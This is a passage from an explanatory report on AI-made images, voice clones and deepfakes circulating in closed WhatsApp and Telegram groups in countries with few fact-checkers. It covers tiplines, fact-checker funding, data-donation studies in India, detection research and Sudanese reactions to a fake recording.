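# Checking synthetic media in closed messaging groups where fact-checkers are few

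## What it takes to check a message in a closed group

Only members can read the messages in a closed messaging group. WhatsApp, Telegram and LINE all host such groups, and hundreds of millions of people get news from them, mixed in with family photographs, prayers and local notices. Some of that news is false, and AI tools now produce some of the false pictures, voice notes and videos. A member who wonders whether a message is true needs a fact-check, which is a published judgement on a claim with the evidence for it, or has to work out the answer alone. Facebook can attach a fact-check to a post, but nobody outside a closed WhatsApp group can do that for its messages, so the member has to find one, often on a cheap phone and in a language in which hardly anyone publishes fact-checks.

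### Why nobody outside can label a message

WhatsApp, owned by Meta, is the largest messaging platform in the world. In *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech*, Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) attribute its popularity to ease of use, the exchange of sound and video, and "zero-rated" phone plans, under which messages on the app are free. Since 2016 WhatsApp has used end-to-end encryption by default, so only the sender and recipients, and not Meta, can read a message.

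In a WhatsApp group, roughly speaking, the sender's phone scrambles the message with a key that the other members' phones also hold. WhatsApp's server passes the scrambled message on to every member and then deletes it, and each phone unscrambles its own copy. When someone leaves the group, the remaining phones switch to new keys so the former member cannot read later messages. The server never holds a readable text or picture that a fact-checker or software could compare with a list of known hoaxes.

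Telegram does not encrypt its chats end to end by default, so the company could in principle read most of them. This does not help fact-checkers outside a private Telegram group, because only members can see its messages. But members can copy a message and send it to an outsider, even from an encrypted chat, and this is how fact-checkers learn about most of what circulates in these groups.

Closed messaging groups lack the system Facebook uses for public posts. On Facebook, a partner fact-checker rates a post, and Meta can then show it to fewer people, attach context and notify those who shared it, according to LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations. Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* describes a working paper led by researchers at Sciences Po in Paris, one of whom spent 18 months as a fact-checker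 at the newswire AFP and collected data on 944 false stories. The team compared stories that AFP checked with similar ones it did not, and found that the programme can reduce a false story's reach, perhaps partly because users themselves become more cautious. The study covers an open platform in France, and the programme's labels and penalties depend on Meta being able to see the post.

WhatsApp can use only what Alphonso and colleagues call content-neutral measures, which work without knowing what a message contains. For example, it can cap the number of chats to which a user forwards a message at once, or mark a message that has passed through a long chain of forwards. Any measure that depends on content has to start with a user. WhatsApp's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the European Union's disinformation code, gives encryption as the reason its fact-checking partnerships "rely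 on user-initiated reporting". A user sends a suspicious message to a fact-checking organisation's account, called a tipline, and the organisation can reply with an article. WhatsApp counts 13 organisations that use its business products to reach users in the EU, which is well served compared with other places.

### Synthetic media, deepfakes and cheapfakes

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI made or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. A cheapfake is media that misleads without AI, such as an old video with a false caption or a crude edit.

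An invented rumour that a bank is about to fail could reach a group in several forms. A voice note that uses a clone of the bank director's voice to confirm the rumour is a deepfake. An AI-made picture of an anonymous crowd outside a branch is synthetic but not a deepfake, because it shows no real person. Real footage of a queue from another year, captioned "this morning", is a cheapfake. AI-made roses in a good-morning greeting are also synthetic, but they don't deceive anyone.

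These words describe how somebody made an item, but the reader mostly wants to know whether to take their money out of the bank. The method still matters to the fact-checker. With old footage, a patient checker can often find and date the original. An entirely generated picture has no original, so the checker must show by other means that the crowd never gathered, or find traces that the software left behind.

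In a February 2026 survey of organisations that have signed the International Fact-Checking Network's code of principles, 49.6% of those that answered called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge to their work and another 42.3% called them a moderate one, according to the network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026). The question was about difficulty, so the answers are little guide to how many fakes there are, since even a rare kind of fake can take up much of a small team's week.

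### How many fact-checkers there are, and who pays them

Countries differ in how much fact-checking they have, though none has perfect fact-checking and few have none. What people can check depends on the number of fact-checkers and the languages they publish in. It also depends on money, the price of mobile data, the reader's schooling, and whether there is a news outlet that people trust enough to settle an argument.

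*2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), the yearly count by the Duke Reporters' Lab in the United States, found 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, working in 116 countries and 70 languages. The number had risen from about 180 at the end of 2016 to a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, ten projects started and more than thirty stopped, the first time in the lab's records that closures outnumbered openings three to one. Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas each lost a few.

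The average is under four projects per country, and most countries have fewer. The United States had 61 at the end of 2025 and India has about two dozen; without them, the average is about three. With so few projects, single events matter. Ryan reports that the founder of Fact-Check Congo had to leave the Republic of the Congo after threats over her reporting, while new projects began in 2025 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and in South Sudan, whose neighbour Sudan is also short of fact-checkers.

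Seventy languages is a small part of the several thousand that people speak, and the figure overstates coverage because a language is counted even if it has only one project. Fact-checkers are trying to work in more languages. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 60.6% of respondents published in more than one language at least occasionally in 2025, up from 52.5% the year before, and more than half used AI for translation. But 36.5% named poor support for languages other than English as an obstacle to using AI tools.

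Most of these organisations are tiny. In the same survey, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and over a third had five or fewer. Nearly three-quarters had a budget under $500,000, and 14.2% had $20,000 or less. 67.2% described their finances as vulnerable and 8.8% as in crisis, meaning trouble with payroll, large deficits or possible closure within six months. The survey covered 141 signatories to the code in 71 countries. It excluded organisations that never signed, which may well be poorer.

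Meta's programme supplied on average 34.3% of the surveyed organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. Of the 85 organisations that detailed their dependence on the programme, 37.7% got more than half their income from it. Grants are now the largest source of revenue, at 46.2%, but they shrank in many places when the United States closed its aid agency, USAID.

Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, but the programme still runs in other countries. According to Indicator, Meta renewed many of its foreign contracts to the end of 2026, often for much less money, and plans to replace the programme everywhere with Community Notes, a system in which volunteer users write the corrections. In September 2026, Meta announced a test of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. The test does not include Brazil.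 The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta gave no date for the switch, and that its Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, asked it not to treat the notes as a replacement, partly because they often rely on fact-checks. LatamChequea counts 14 organisations in the region that take part in the fact-checking programme.

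What volunteers choose to correct may differ a good deal from what fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on just 3.0% of them, against 20.5% for the older notes system on X. Meta's answer was that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks used to, and that its system is young. Both things can be true. (Mantzarlis once directed the International Fact-Checking Network and helped to set up Meta's programme, so he is not a neutral party.)

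Meta's labels and notes appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, so they don't directly affect WhatsApp groups. But the Facebook contract often pays the same people who answer WhatsApp users' questions, and if it ends, they may no longer be able to answer them.

### The price of looking something up

A fact-check on the web only helps people who can open it. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026), the registration of a chatbot trial in Benin, reports that the country has 16.4 million mobile connections, equal to 110% of its population, but that only 32% of people have internet access. It also reports that people in sub-Saharan Africa pay on average 2.4% of their monthly income for one gigabyte of data. At that rate, someone earning $100 a month would pay $2.40 for a gigabyte, which a few videos can use up. The registration gives no source or year for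 its figures, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

Phones also make checking harder. Eke and colleagues point to small screens and the difficulty of comparing sources without tabs, and they cite research in which people who go online only by phone often rely on one or two apps. Zero-rated plans make this worse. Where WhatsApp is free and the rest of the internet is not, people can receive a false video for free but have to pay for data to open the article that refutes it. Replying with a short text or voice note in the chat avoids that charge.

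### How people with little money or schooling check now

People without access to a fact-checker still check the messages they get. *Towards Misinformation Resilience in Pakistan* (Sohail, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest look at how they do it. The researchers worked with 41 adults in manual, skilled and service jobs, who described themselves as low-literate and earned on average less than the minimum wage of 40,000 rupees (about $141) a month. They recruited participants through trusted contacts at factories and in neighbourhoods that employ domestic staff. They interviewed 30 participants in Urdu for about twenty minutes each, held design workshops with ten, and tested prototypes of an app.

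Of the 30 people, 22 had drifted away from television and now relied almost entirely on their phones. They came across news while scrolling through Facebook, TikTok or WhatsApp for other reasons. They first judged a message by instinct. Some knew the signs of an edited video, but people usually trusted a message that looked real or came in an authoritative voice. "If it looks real, then it probably is," one said.

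When participants could not judge a message by feeling alone, they asked an elder, an educated relative or a religious leader. This saves effort and often makes sense, since that person may well know more. But false messages come through the same people, and participants said they accepted what close contacts forwarded without checking it.

Ten of the 30 participants said that people should ideally check a suspicious item against an established broadcaster such as Geo News or ARY News, but they almost never did so themselves. One explained that checking meant finding the broadcasters' YouTube channels, searching for the story, comparing several reports and then deciding, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. These participants still trusted established media but did not have the time to check them. A campaign urging them to consult reliable sources seems unlikely to help, because they already agree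 with it.

Participants also spoke of a duty to warn others about scams and physical dangers, and one described passing on religious messages as a form of continuing charity. The same sense of duty led some to keep quiet when in doubt or to correct what they had sent, and some feared the sin of spreading a falsehood about religion. A conscientious person may therefore forward a warning about a kidnapper before checking it, because staying silent seems more harmful than being wrong.

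In the workshops, Sohail and colleagues showed participants 12 fabricated posts. Participants began sceptical, but familiar signs of credibility and a fit with what they already thought of a politician often persuaded them. They spotted an AI-generated video at once because the voice and lips did not match, but better software removes that flaw, so people cannot rely on it for long. Because all 12 posts were false, the exercise could not show whether participants would have doubted true posts just as much. Several interviews suggest that they might have. People spoke of being worn out by deception, and one said that even the truth becomes hard to believe after so many lies.

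When asked what would help, participants wanted voice before text, a clear verdict with the reason for it, and something they could post back into a family group to settle the matter. The researchers built these features into their app, Pehchaan ("recognition"), and 15 people tried it. They rated it 4.83 out of 5 for helpfulness, and nine of them picked the WhatsApp-like chat assistant as the most valuable part. However, a researcher played the part of the AI, and nobody measured whether users got better at telling true from false. The study is good evidence about the habits and wishes, mostly self-reported, of one group of Pakistani workers, but it doesn't show how common each habit is in Pakistan or elsewhere.

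### Five steps to a correction

Five things must happen for a person in a closed group to become correctly informed by asking about a message. They must doubt the message and ask a person or service about it. An answer must arrive before they act on the message or pass it on. The answer must be correct, and they must believe it.

People drop out at each step, and *Policy Directions on Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech* (Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the reasons. Users tend to trust what friends, family and colleagues send, so many never doubt it, and only some of those who doubt it send it to a fact-checker. A fact-check does not always reach those who saw the original. Some who receive it carry on as before, especially if the false story had a stronger emotional pull.

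A reader has to get through every step, so the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances for each step. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that someone who has passed all the earlier steps will pass that one.

| Step | Invented chance | Readers left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts the message | 0.3 | 300 |
| Asks about it | 0.1 | 30 |
| Gets an answer in time | 0.5 | 15 |
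| The answer is right | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Believes the answer | 0.6 | 8.1 |

That is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0081, or about 8 readers in 1,000. If a fact-checking organisation hired enough staff to answer everyone who asks in time, the 0.5 would rise to 1 and the result would double to 0.0162, or about 16 in 1,000. Doubling any other number in the chain would have the same effect, but some can rise further than others. Perfect accuracy would raise the original 8 only to 9, while having every doubter ask would raise it to 81.

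The same arithmetic explains how a service can look excellent to its users but make little difference to a group. Of the 30 people who asked, 8 (27%) ended up with a correct belief because of the answer. A study that recruits only people who have already sent in a question includes those 30 but misses the other 970. The service also gives some wrong answers, and if people believe them as readily as right ones, it misleads about one reader in 1,000.

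Even 8 in 1,000 may be too high as a count of changed minds, because people who doubt a message enough to ask about it are often already inclined to reject it. In another respect the estimate is too low, because it covers only people who look for an answer themselves. If one member asks and posts the reply in the group, it also reaches those who never doubted the message, and the first two steps no longer apply to them. With the same invented numbers, that leaves 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27, or 270 in 1,000. This assumes that everyone reads the reply and that people who had no doubts believe it as readily as the person who asked, though they may well not.

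## How much synthetic media circulates in closed groups

In mid-2024, about 1% of images in a large sample of WhatsApp groups in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, were AI-generated. Most of these were greetings or devotional art. Chauchard and Garimella (2026) estimated this in *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, using messages that thousands of people had agreed to share. The figure is more than two years old, and since then some fact-checkers in India and Brazil have seen AI-generated items grow from less than a tenth of their work to a fifth or a quarter.

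### Getting messages out of a private group

Many researchers have studied WhatsApp by joining large public groups, which anyone with the link can enter. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites an estimate from such groups that up to 13% of images during India's 2019 election were false or misleading. But private groups carry the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages, according to *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on detecting trends in encrypted chats. Outsiders can study private groups only with a member's help.

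Researchers get that help through data donation, in which users consent to hand over messages from their own groups, stripped of identifying details. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) describes the tool behind most of the evidence in this section. A fieldworker from a survey firm visits a person at home and explains the study. If the person agrees, they scan a QR code with their phone, as they would to link WhatsApp to a computer. The tool then lists their groups and preselects those with at least four members and 15 messages in the past two weeks. Donors can deselect any group, but they cannot add smaller or quieter groups, or one-to-one chats. They share up to two months of past messages, two months of future ones, or both, and receive a reward such as phone credit.

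The other members of the group have not consented, so the tool removes names, phone numbers and email addresses before it stores the text. It also blurs faces in pictures, unless a picture has appeared in at least five groups and contains nothing personal. Staff then look for identifying details that the software missed. The fieldworker never sees the messages.

Few people agree to donate their WhatsApp data. In August 2023 Garimella and Chauchard tried a random sample in one district of Uttar Pradesh, planning to approach 800 people, but gave up after six days because the share who donated never passed 15%. The donation rate was almost three times higher among some demographic groups, such as young men. More than half of those approached could not have taken part because they had no smartphone, no mobile data or hardly any WhatsApp activity. The researchers then switched to quotas, with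 many recruiters each signing up a few donors near their own homes, in fixed proportions by demographic group. That gave them 379 donors and 1,094 groups in one district. Quotas can balance a sample by age or religion, but they can't correct for other differences between people who agree to link their phone to a stranger's tablet and people who refuse.

Eligibility rules exclude more groups from the data than donors do. The Indian donors belonged to an average of about 16 groups each, but only 3.3 qualified, so the rules excluded about four in five. Donors shared 2.9 of the eligible groups, withholding roughly one in eight, and those withheld may have been the most embarrassing. The median donated group had 104 members. Data donation therefore shows what circulates in big, busy groups but provides little evidence about quiet family chats. Upper-caste and Hindu donors also had more large groups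 than lower-caste and Muslim donors, so message counts overrepresent what upper-caste and Hindu donors receive.

### The 2024 count in Uttar Pradesh

For the 2026 paper, Chauchard and Garimella recruited 3,547 participants in nine districts of Uttar Pradesh. The participants donated data from about 6,500 groups, including 5.5 million messages and 2.1 million images, from March to July 2024, a period that included the general election. Nemani and Garimella describe what appears to be the same collection in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, but give 3,127 participants, 4,818 groups and the months April to September. The two papers presumably used different subsets of the data, which should not change percentages much.

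To find the AI-made images, Chauchard and Garimella ran a random tenth of the total, about 210,000 images, through Gemma 3 27B, an open-weights model from Google that can interpret pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4o then checked the images that Gemma had flagged, and human experts reviewed 3,158 of them. In the end, 0.7% of the sample, or about 1,500 images, were classed as AI-made, so the experts seem to have rejected around half of the images they reviewed.

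GPT-4o and the experts could throw out Gemma's false alarms, but they never saw the AI images that Gemma had let through as real. The researchers therefore had to estimate Gemma's recall, which is the share of AI images it catches. They tested it on an outside collection of images of known origin and also audited a sample of the images it had discarded. The correction works like this:

true share = detected share ÷ recall

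Correcting the figure from 0.7% to about 1.1% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 1.8%) implies a recall of roughly 0.64.

Recall depended heavily on which generator made the image. Gemma caught 98% of test images from Stable Diffusion XL but only 49% of those from FLUX.1, and it generally missed images from the most photorealistic generators most often. A filter of this kind relies almost entirely on visible signs such as glossy skin, garbled lettering or extra fingers, and more photorealistic generators leave fewer of them.

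If every AI image in the groups had been as easy to catch as Stable Diffusion XL's, the true share would be 0.7 ÷ 0.98, or 0.71%. If they had all been as hard as FLUX.1's, it would be 0.7 ÷ 0.49, or 1.43%. With an imaginary generator that Gemma caught one time in ten, it would be 7%. The right correction thus depends on which generators people in Uttar Pradesh were using, and nobody knows that. The audit of discarded images gets around the problem in part, because those images came from the groups themselves, but a good enough fake will fool an auditor too. Chauchard and Garimella treat 1.1% as a lower bound, and that seems right. (Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 only in August 2024, so few if any of these images can have come from it. Its miss rate is a bigger worry for anyone who repeats the count with the same filter now.)

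The breakdown by content covers only the images that the researchers caught, so it probably under-represents deceptive ones. A faked news photograph is meant to pass for real, which makes it harder to recognise than an AI painting of a god.

With that caution, 67% of the AI images were what Chauchard and Garimella call phatic, meaning that they keep people in touch but convey little information, as a good-morning card does. Another 23% were art or entertainment. Only 3.7% were explicitly political, or about one in 4,000 of all the images sampled. About 3.1% were partisan, and 84% of those favoured the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), though that percentage is based on fewer than fifty images. About 1% were hate speech. False claims were rare and tended to be quack health advice or pictures of unrealistically gleaming public works. AI images were about twice as common in religious and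 Hindu nationalist or BJP groups as would be expected from the number of such groups.

Politics was much more prominent in the groups as a whole. Nemani and Garimella classed 16.1% of content as political, though only about a tenth of the groups were political by name. They used a different set of categories and counted text and video as well. So in the spring of 2024, politics seems to have made up a smaller share of people's use of AI image tools than of their use of WhatsApp.

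AI images were also less likely than others to carry the "forwarded many times" label, which WhatsApp puts on messages forwarded through a long chain. Chauchard and Garimella suggest that the synthetic look puts people off. The images' subject matter could also explain the difference. In Nemani and Garimella's data, 0.67% of greeting images carried the label, against 1.43% of political images and 5.67% of images of violence. If most AI images are greetings, they would carry the label less often than average however they were made. Comparing AI greetings with ordinary greetings would show which explanation is right.

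The 1.1% figure covers only still images, so it excludes cloned voices and faked speeches on video. Political material spreads best as video; Nemani and Garimella found the label on 10.3% of political videos. A low share of AI images is therefore weak evidence about the deepfakes that worry people most.

### Viral messages in India, Indonesia and Colombia

An earlier collection did include video and sound, but only for messages that had already gone viral. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella examined more than 2,000 items marked "forwarded many times" from August to October 2023, donated by about 400 people in rural India, and found fewer than a dozen that were AI-made. Tech Policy Press reports on what seems to be a later version of the same collection, with 500 users and 1,858 viral messages, of which 1% contained AI content, which would be about 19 items. The share is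 tiny in both counts, but the second has over 50% more AI items, which shows how much a count by eye depends on the person counting.

These few items were less benign than the 2024 greetings. They included pictures of a futuristic railway station, passed off as the new one at Ayodhya, a synthetic image of the Israeli army in Gaza, and a video of a muscular Hindu monk speaking hatefully about Muslims. There were also erotic and inspirational clips. Garimella found no AI-written text, but he notes that such text is hard to recognise, so he may have missed some.

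Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2025), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, used the same donation tool in three countries and collected 1,391 viral messages. Local annotators classed 26% of the messages from India as misinformation, 30.5% of those from Indonesia and 10.5% of those from Colombia. Nearly half of the false items in each country were videos. The samples were small and unrepresentative: 31 Hindu men from one village in Jharkhand, 74 Indonesian university students who answered a call on Twitter, and 75 Colombians from a database of research volunteers who are probably left-leaning and well educated. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates of national rates, and they apply only to viral messages, which made up about 1% of the traffic in Uttar Pradesh.

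The study had no category for AI-made content, so it can't be used to estimate how much circulates. It does show that old false material continues to spread. Published fact-checks already existed for 60 of the 158 false items in India, 17 of 53 in Indonesia and 20 of 64 in Colombia. A story about escaped convicts who abduct children has circulated in Latin America since 2016. It reappeared in Colombia, sometimes reworded, in unconnected groups on the same day. Someone who wants to frighten a group can forward that story for free, so they have little need to generate an image.

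### What people used the tools for

Interviews with people who make political content suggest another reason why so few deepfakes appeared in 2024. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people in Taiwan around the January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its election in June. The Taiwan group consisted of fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track manipulation. The India group also included influencers, advertisers and political consultants.

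Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. Influencers flattered Narendra Modi by surrounding him with religious imagery that was obviously made with AI. Campaigns dubbed a candidate's speeches into other languages with the candidate's permission, which was also flattering, but voters might not notice the AI. Somebody attacked two opposition leaders by putting their faces into a Bollywood scene in which the characters lament their failures, and the use of AI was obvious. The researchers use "deepfake" only for hidden attacks, such as a speech altered to include something scandalous. By this definition, which is narrower than the usual one, deepfakes were a small part of what people made.

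The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they didn't need to deceive anyone to do that. One consultant described making an image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI but still take in the message. Obvious fakes were also safer for the creators. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry and Modi condemned the technology, the founder of one AI company began putting a visible watermark on his work. The head of a social media firm said that clients would drop him if they caught him doing something shady.

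In Taiwan, interviewees who track manipulation worried more about volume. They described networks of accounts that used AI to reword one message many times so that it looked like many people's independent opinions. They said these networks could now write well in several languages. A count of AI images would miss this text. The interviews cover what people noticed, much of it on open platforms, and include no rates for closed groups.

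Fear of the law or of losing clients restrains people who work under their own names but, as Daepp and colleagues point out, does little to restrain anonymous accounts or anyone operating from abroad. A restraint that held during an election campaign might therefore not hold in a war.

### Whether the low share still holds

*BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a sustained campaign of deepfakes of prominent Indians, much of it after the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, published 45 fact-checks on the campaign, 22 of them about military leaders. The fakes showed India's chief of defence staff and the head of its navy making false admissions about the fighting, and Modi and his ministers apologising to Pakistan. BOOM traced part of the campaign to accounts on X, an open platform, but did not measure how much of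 it reached WhatsApp groups.

Yearly totals from BOOM and the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa show a sharp rise in AI-made items. Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026) reports Lupa's totals. Alt News, another Indian fact-checking site, checked 39 AI-made videos or images in 2025. Totals marked "about" are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

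| Fact-checker | AI-made items in 2024 | AI-made items in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| BOOM, India | 108 of about 1,290 (8.35%) | 219 of 1,067 (20.5%) |
| Lupa, Brazil | 39 of about 850 (4.6%) | 159 of about 640 (25%) |
| Alt News, India | no figure | 39 of 486 (8%) |

The percentages exaggerate the growth somewhat, because BOOM and Lupa both published fewer fact-checks in 2025. If their totals had stayed the same, AI-made items would have reached 17% at BOOM and 19% at Lupa. But the number of AI-made items still doubled at BOOM and quadrupled at Lupa in a year.

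The change is harder to interpret for closed groups. Fact-checkers differ in what they choose to check, and BOOM's share was two and a half times that of Alt News in the same country and year. BOOM's 219 items include 78 pieces of what it calls "AI slop", mass-produced filler such as a 120-foot snake at a Hindu festival, which another newsroom might ignore. Much of the material also comes from outside closed groups. Lupa linked almost 90% of its 2024 cases to WhatsApp but only 46% of those in 2025, and it attributes the drop to falsehoods spreading over more platforms rather than to fewer falsehoods on WhatsApp. Most importantly, these are shares of suspicious items, while the 1.1% from Uttar Pradesh is a share of all images, including ordinary ones such as pictures of birthday cakes. Synthetic media could therefore make up a quarter of Lupa's fact-checks and one in a hundred WhatsApp images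 in the same month.

A like-for-like comparison needs fact-checkers' figures from both 2024 and 2025. During the 2024 Indian election, Project Shakti, a fact-checking effort backed by Google, found that 2% of the stories it reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI-made content, according to Tech Policy Press. During the 2025 Bihar state election, BOOM published 77 fact-checks, 9 of which (12%) concerned deepfakes of political leaders. The figures come from different organisations and elections, but the increase is consistent with the direction of the yearly totals.

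For 2026 the evidence is thinner. Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reports that deepfakes circulated before that year's elections in Assam, West Bengal, Tamil Nadu, Kerala and Puducherry, but gives no count. In Britain, where fact-checking coverage is much better, the charity Full Fact reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-made content is now nearly a quarter of what it checks. In Pakistan the fact-checking project iVerify also sees more synthetic content, but Dawn (2026) reports that WhatsApp remained "largely unobservable" to it.

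Tipline submissions come closer to what closed groups receive, but a specialised tipline can mislead about how common synthetic media is. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit asks the public for suspected deepfakes (World Economic Forum, 2024), so a high share of AI-generated media among its submissions would mostly reflect what it asked for.

Chauchard and Garimella give cost and effort as reasons for the low share in 2024, but both have fallen since. Garimella noted that the video of the hateful monk took separate work on the picture, the voice and the music. Current generators can produce video and sound together from a written prompt. About 22 million Indians use AI to create or enhance pictures, according to a survey by the polling platform LocalCircles cited by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025).

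If AI images in the Uttar Pradesh groups had grown as fast as BOOM's count did from 2024 to 2025, they would have reached about 2% of all images by 2025. At Lupa's rate of growth, they would have reached 4% or 5%. These figures are guesses and could easily be too low, because fact-checkers never see the greetings that made up most of the AI images. The 1% figure is no longer a reliable description of the present. The finding that most falsehoods are made without AI has held up better. Even in 2025, between 75% and 92% of the items that these three organisations checked were not AI-made, so a false message in a group is still more likely to be a cheapfake or an ordinary rumour than a deepfake.

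## How synthetic media change what people believe

Even a few deepfakes can harm the members of a closed group. Members may believe a fake and vote, flee or turn on a neighbour because of it. They may hear so much about fakes that they dismiss a genuine recording. They may also send money to a fraudster who imitates a minister's face or a cousin's voice.

Each of these harms needs its own evidence. For belief, the most useful measure is discernment, the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones, because people can't score well on it by calling everything fake. Fraud is harder to detect in surveys of belief because a fraudster can profit by deceiving only a tiny fraction of an audience.

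### Recognising a fake voice or face

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which players hear one English speech clip at a time, judge whether it is real or fake, and then learn the answer. About half the clips are real. The game had 472 players in 2021. In the 2026 study, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements, and the fakes came from 138 speech generators.

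| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips that players believed | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Fake clips that players believed | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Discernment, in percentage points | 45.6 | 35.3 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in fakes about as well as before but have grown suspicious of real speech. The last row, which follows from their figures, suggests instead that players got worse at telling real from fake, and that they kept catching about the same share of fakes only because they called more of everything fake.

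The comparison between the years is rough. At least some of the real clips in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and they may have been harder to recognise as real. The players were also self-selected and mostly young. Players caught 61.3% of the clips made with commercial voice generators, which anyone can pay to use. This result is probably the most relevant to a fake made today.

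A chat contains far fewer fakes than the game does. If 1% of the recordings in a group were fake, roughly the share of AI-made images in the Uttar Pradesh groups in 2024, and members judged recordings as the 2026 players did, they would catch 7 of the 10 fakes in every 1,000 recordings. They would also call about 355 of the 990 real recordings fake, so only about one in fifty of the recordings they called fake would be fake.

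People rarely inspect a message that closely unless something prompts them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes an experiment in which participants watched four real videos and one deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos. When warned that at least one video was fake, 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake alone, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Among those who flagged a single video, about two in five chose correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. The warning helped some people find the fake, but it led even more to doubt real videos.

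People do better with famous speakers. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports that members of an online panel judged between 72% and 87% of political clips correctly, depending on the type. They did worst on presidential deepfakes that used a computer-generated voice, and better when an actor supplied the voice.

A voice note from a relative is a harder case. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure matters more for fraud, because someone who hears a cousin asking for money is thinking about the cousin, not about whether the voice is AI-generated.

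### Evidence from outside rich countries

Most of this research comes from well-served populations. Ventura (2024), in *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, notes that over 80% of studies on correcting misinformation focus on the Global North. Language may matter less than expected, at least among widely spoken languages. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, close to the game's figure. Results may differ for smaller languages because the fakes themselves differ. In *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* (African Arguments, 2024), a Sudanese AI researcher said that voice clones in Sudanese dialects sounded robotic even to inexperienced listeners. He expected the clones to improve, so these flaws are unlikely to help listeners detect fakes for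 long.

Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes*, surveyed people in China, the United States and six Southeast Asian countries about well-known deepfakes, including one of Kim Kardashian. Those who had seen a deepfake before were more likely to think it accurate. Psychologists call the tendency for familiar claims to feel truer the illusory truth effect. But a survey could also show this pattern if people who believed a clip the first time remember it better.

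Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* reports on a study of 8,070 people, in which participants in Singapore were the least likely to believe deepfakes, followed by those in Vietnam and the Philippines. Americans did worse than people in these last two countries, which are much poorer. Vietnamese and Filipino participants may be better at spotting fakes, or they may be more suspicious of everything, and belief in fakes alone cannot show which.

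In *Understanding the Impact of Digital Literacy on Misinformation in Pakistan* (2026), the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) describes its experiment among people with low digital literacy. Participants heard true and false news stories, all in cloned voices of public figures, and the researchers randomly assigned a voice to each story. This design can separate the speaker's effect on belief from the story's. If people believe the same sentence more readily from a politician they like, the difference must come from the speaker. The project summary gives no results.

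### Three recordings from the war in Sudan

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence on how people in a country with few fact-checkers respond to deepfakes comes from Sudan. Since April 2023 the army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied how Sudanese people reacted to recordings from the war. Much of her material comes from Beam Reports, the only Sudanese organisation in Meta's fact-checking programme.

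Mohamed found few deepfakes in Sudan, where most false material was text or real footage taken out of context. That may have changed, as Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026) describes an information environment that generative AI has substantially altered.

In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, posted on X a recording in which al-Burhan appeared to order attacks on civilians. Beam Reports found that it was AI-generated. According to African Arguments, the recording drew about 230,000 views and well-known Sudanese politicians shared it. Mohamed took 106 of the most-liked comments and labelled 82.1% of them as distrusting and 9.4% as trusting.

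At first sight, the Sudanese public saw through the fake. But Mohamed counted a comment as distrusting if it rejected either the recording or Gould's caption, which called al-Burhan the head of the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan. She then coded the reasons in the distrusting comments, up to three for each:

| Reason | Share of all reasons |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the source | 37% |
| Factual objections to the story | 19.2% |
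| Accepts the recording but rejects the caption | 16.4% |
| Support for al-Burhan or the army | 15.1% |
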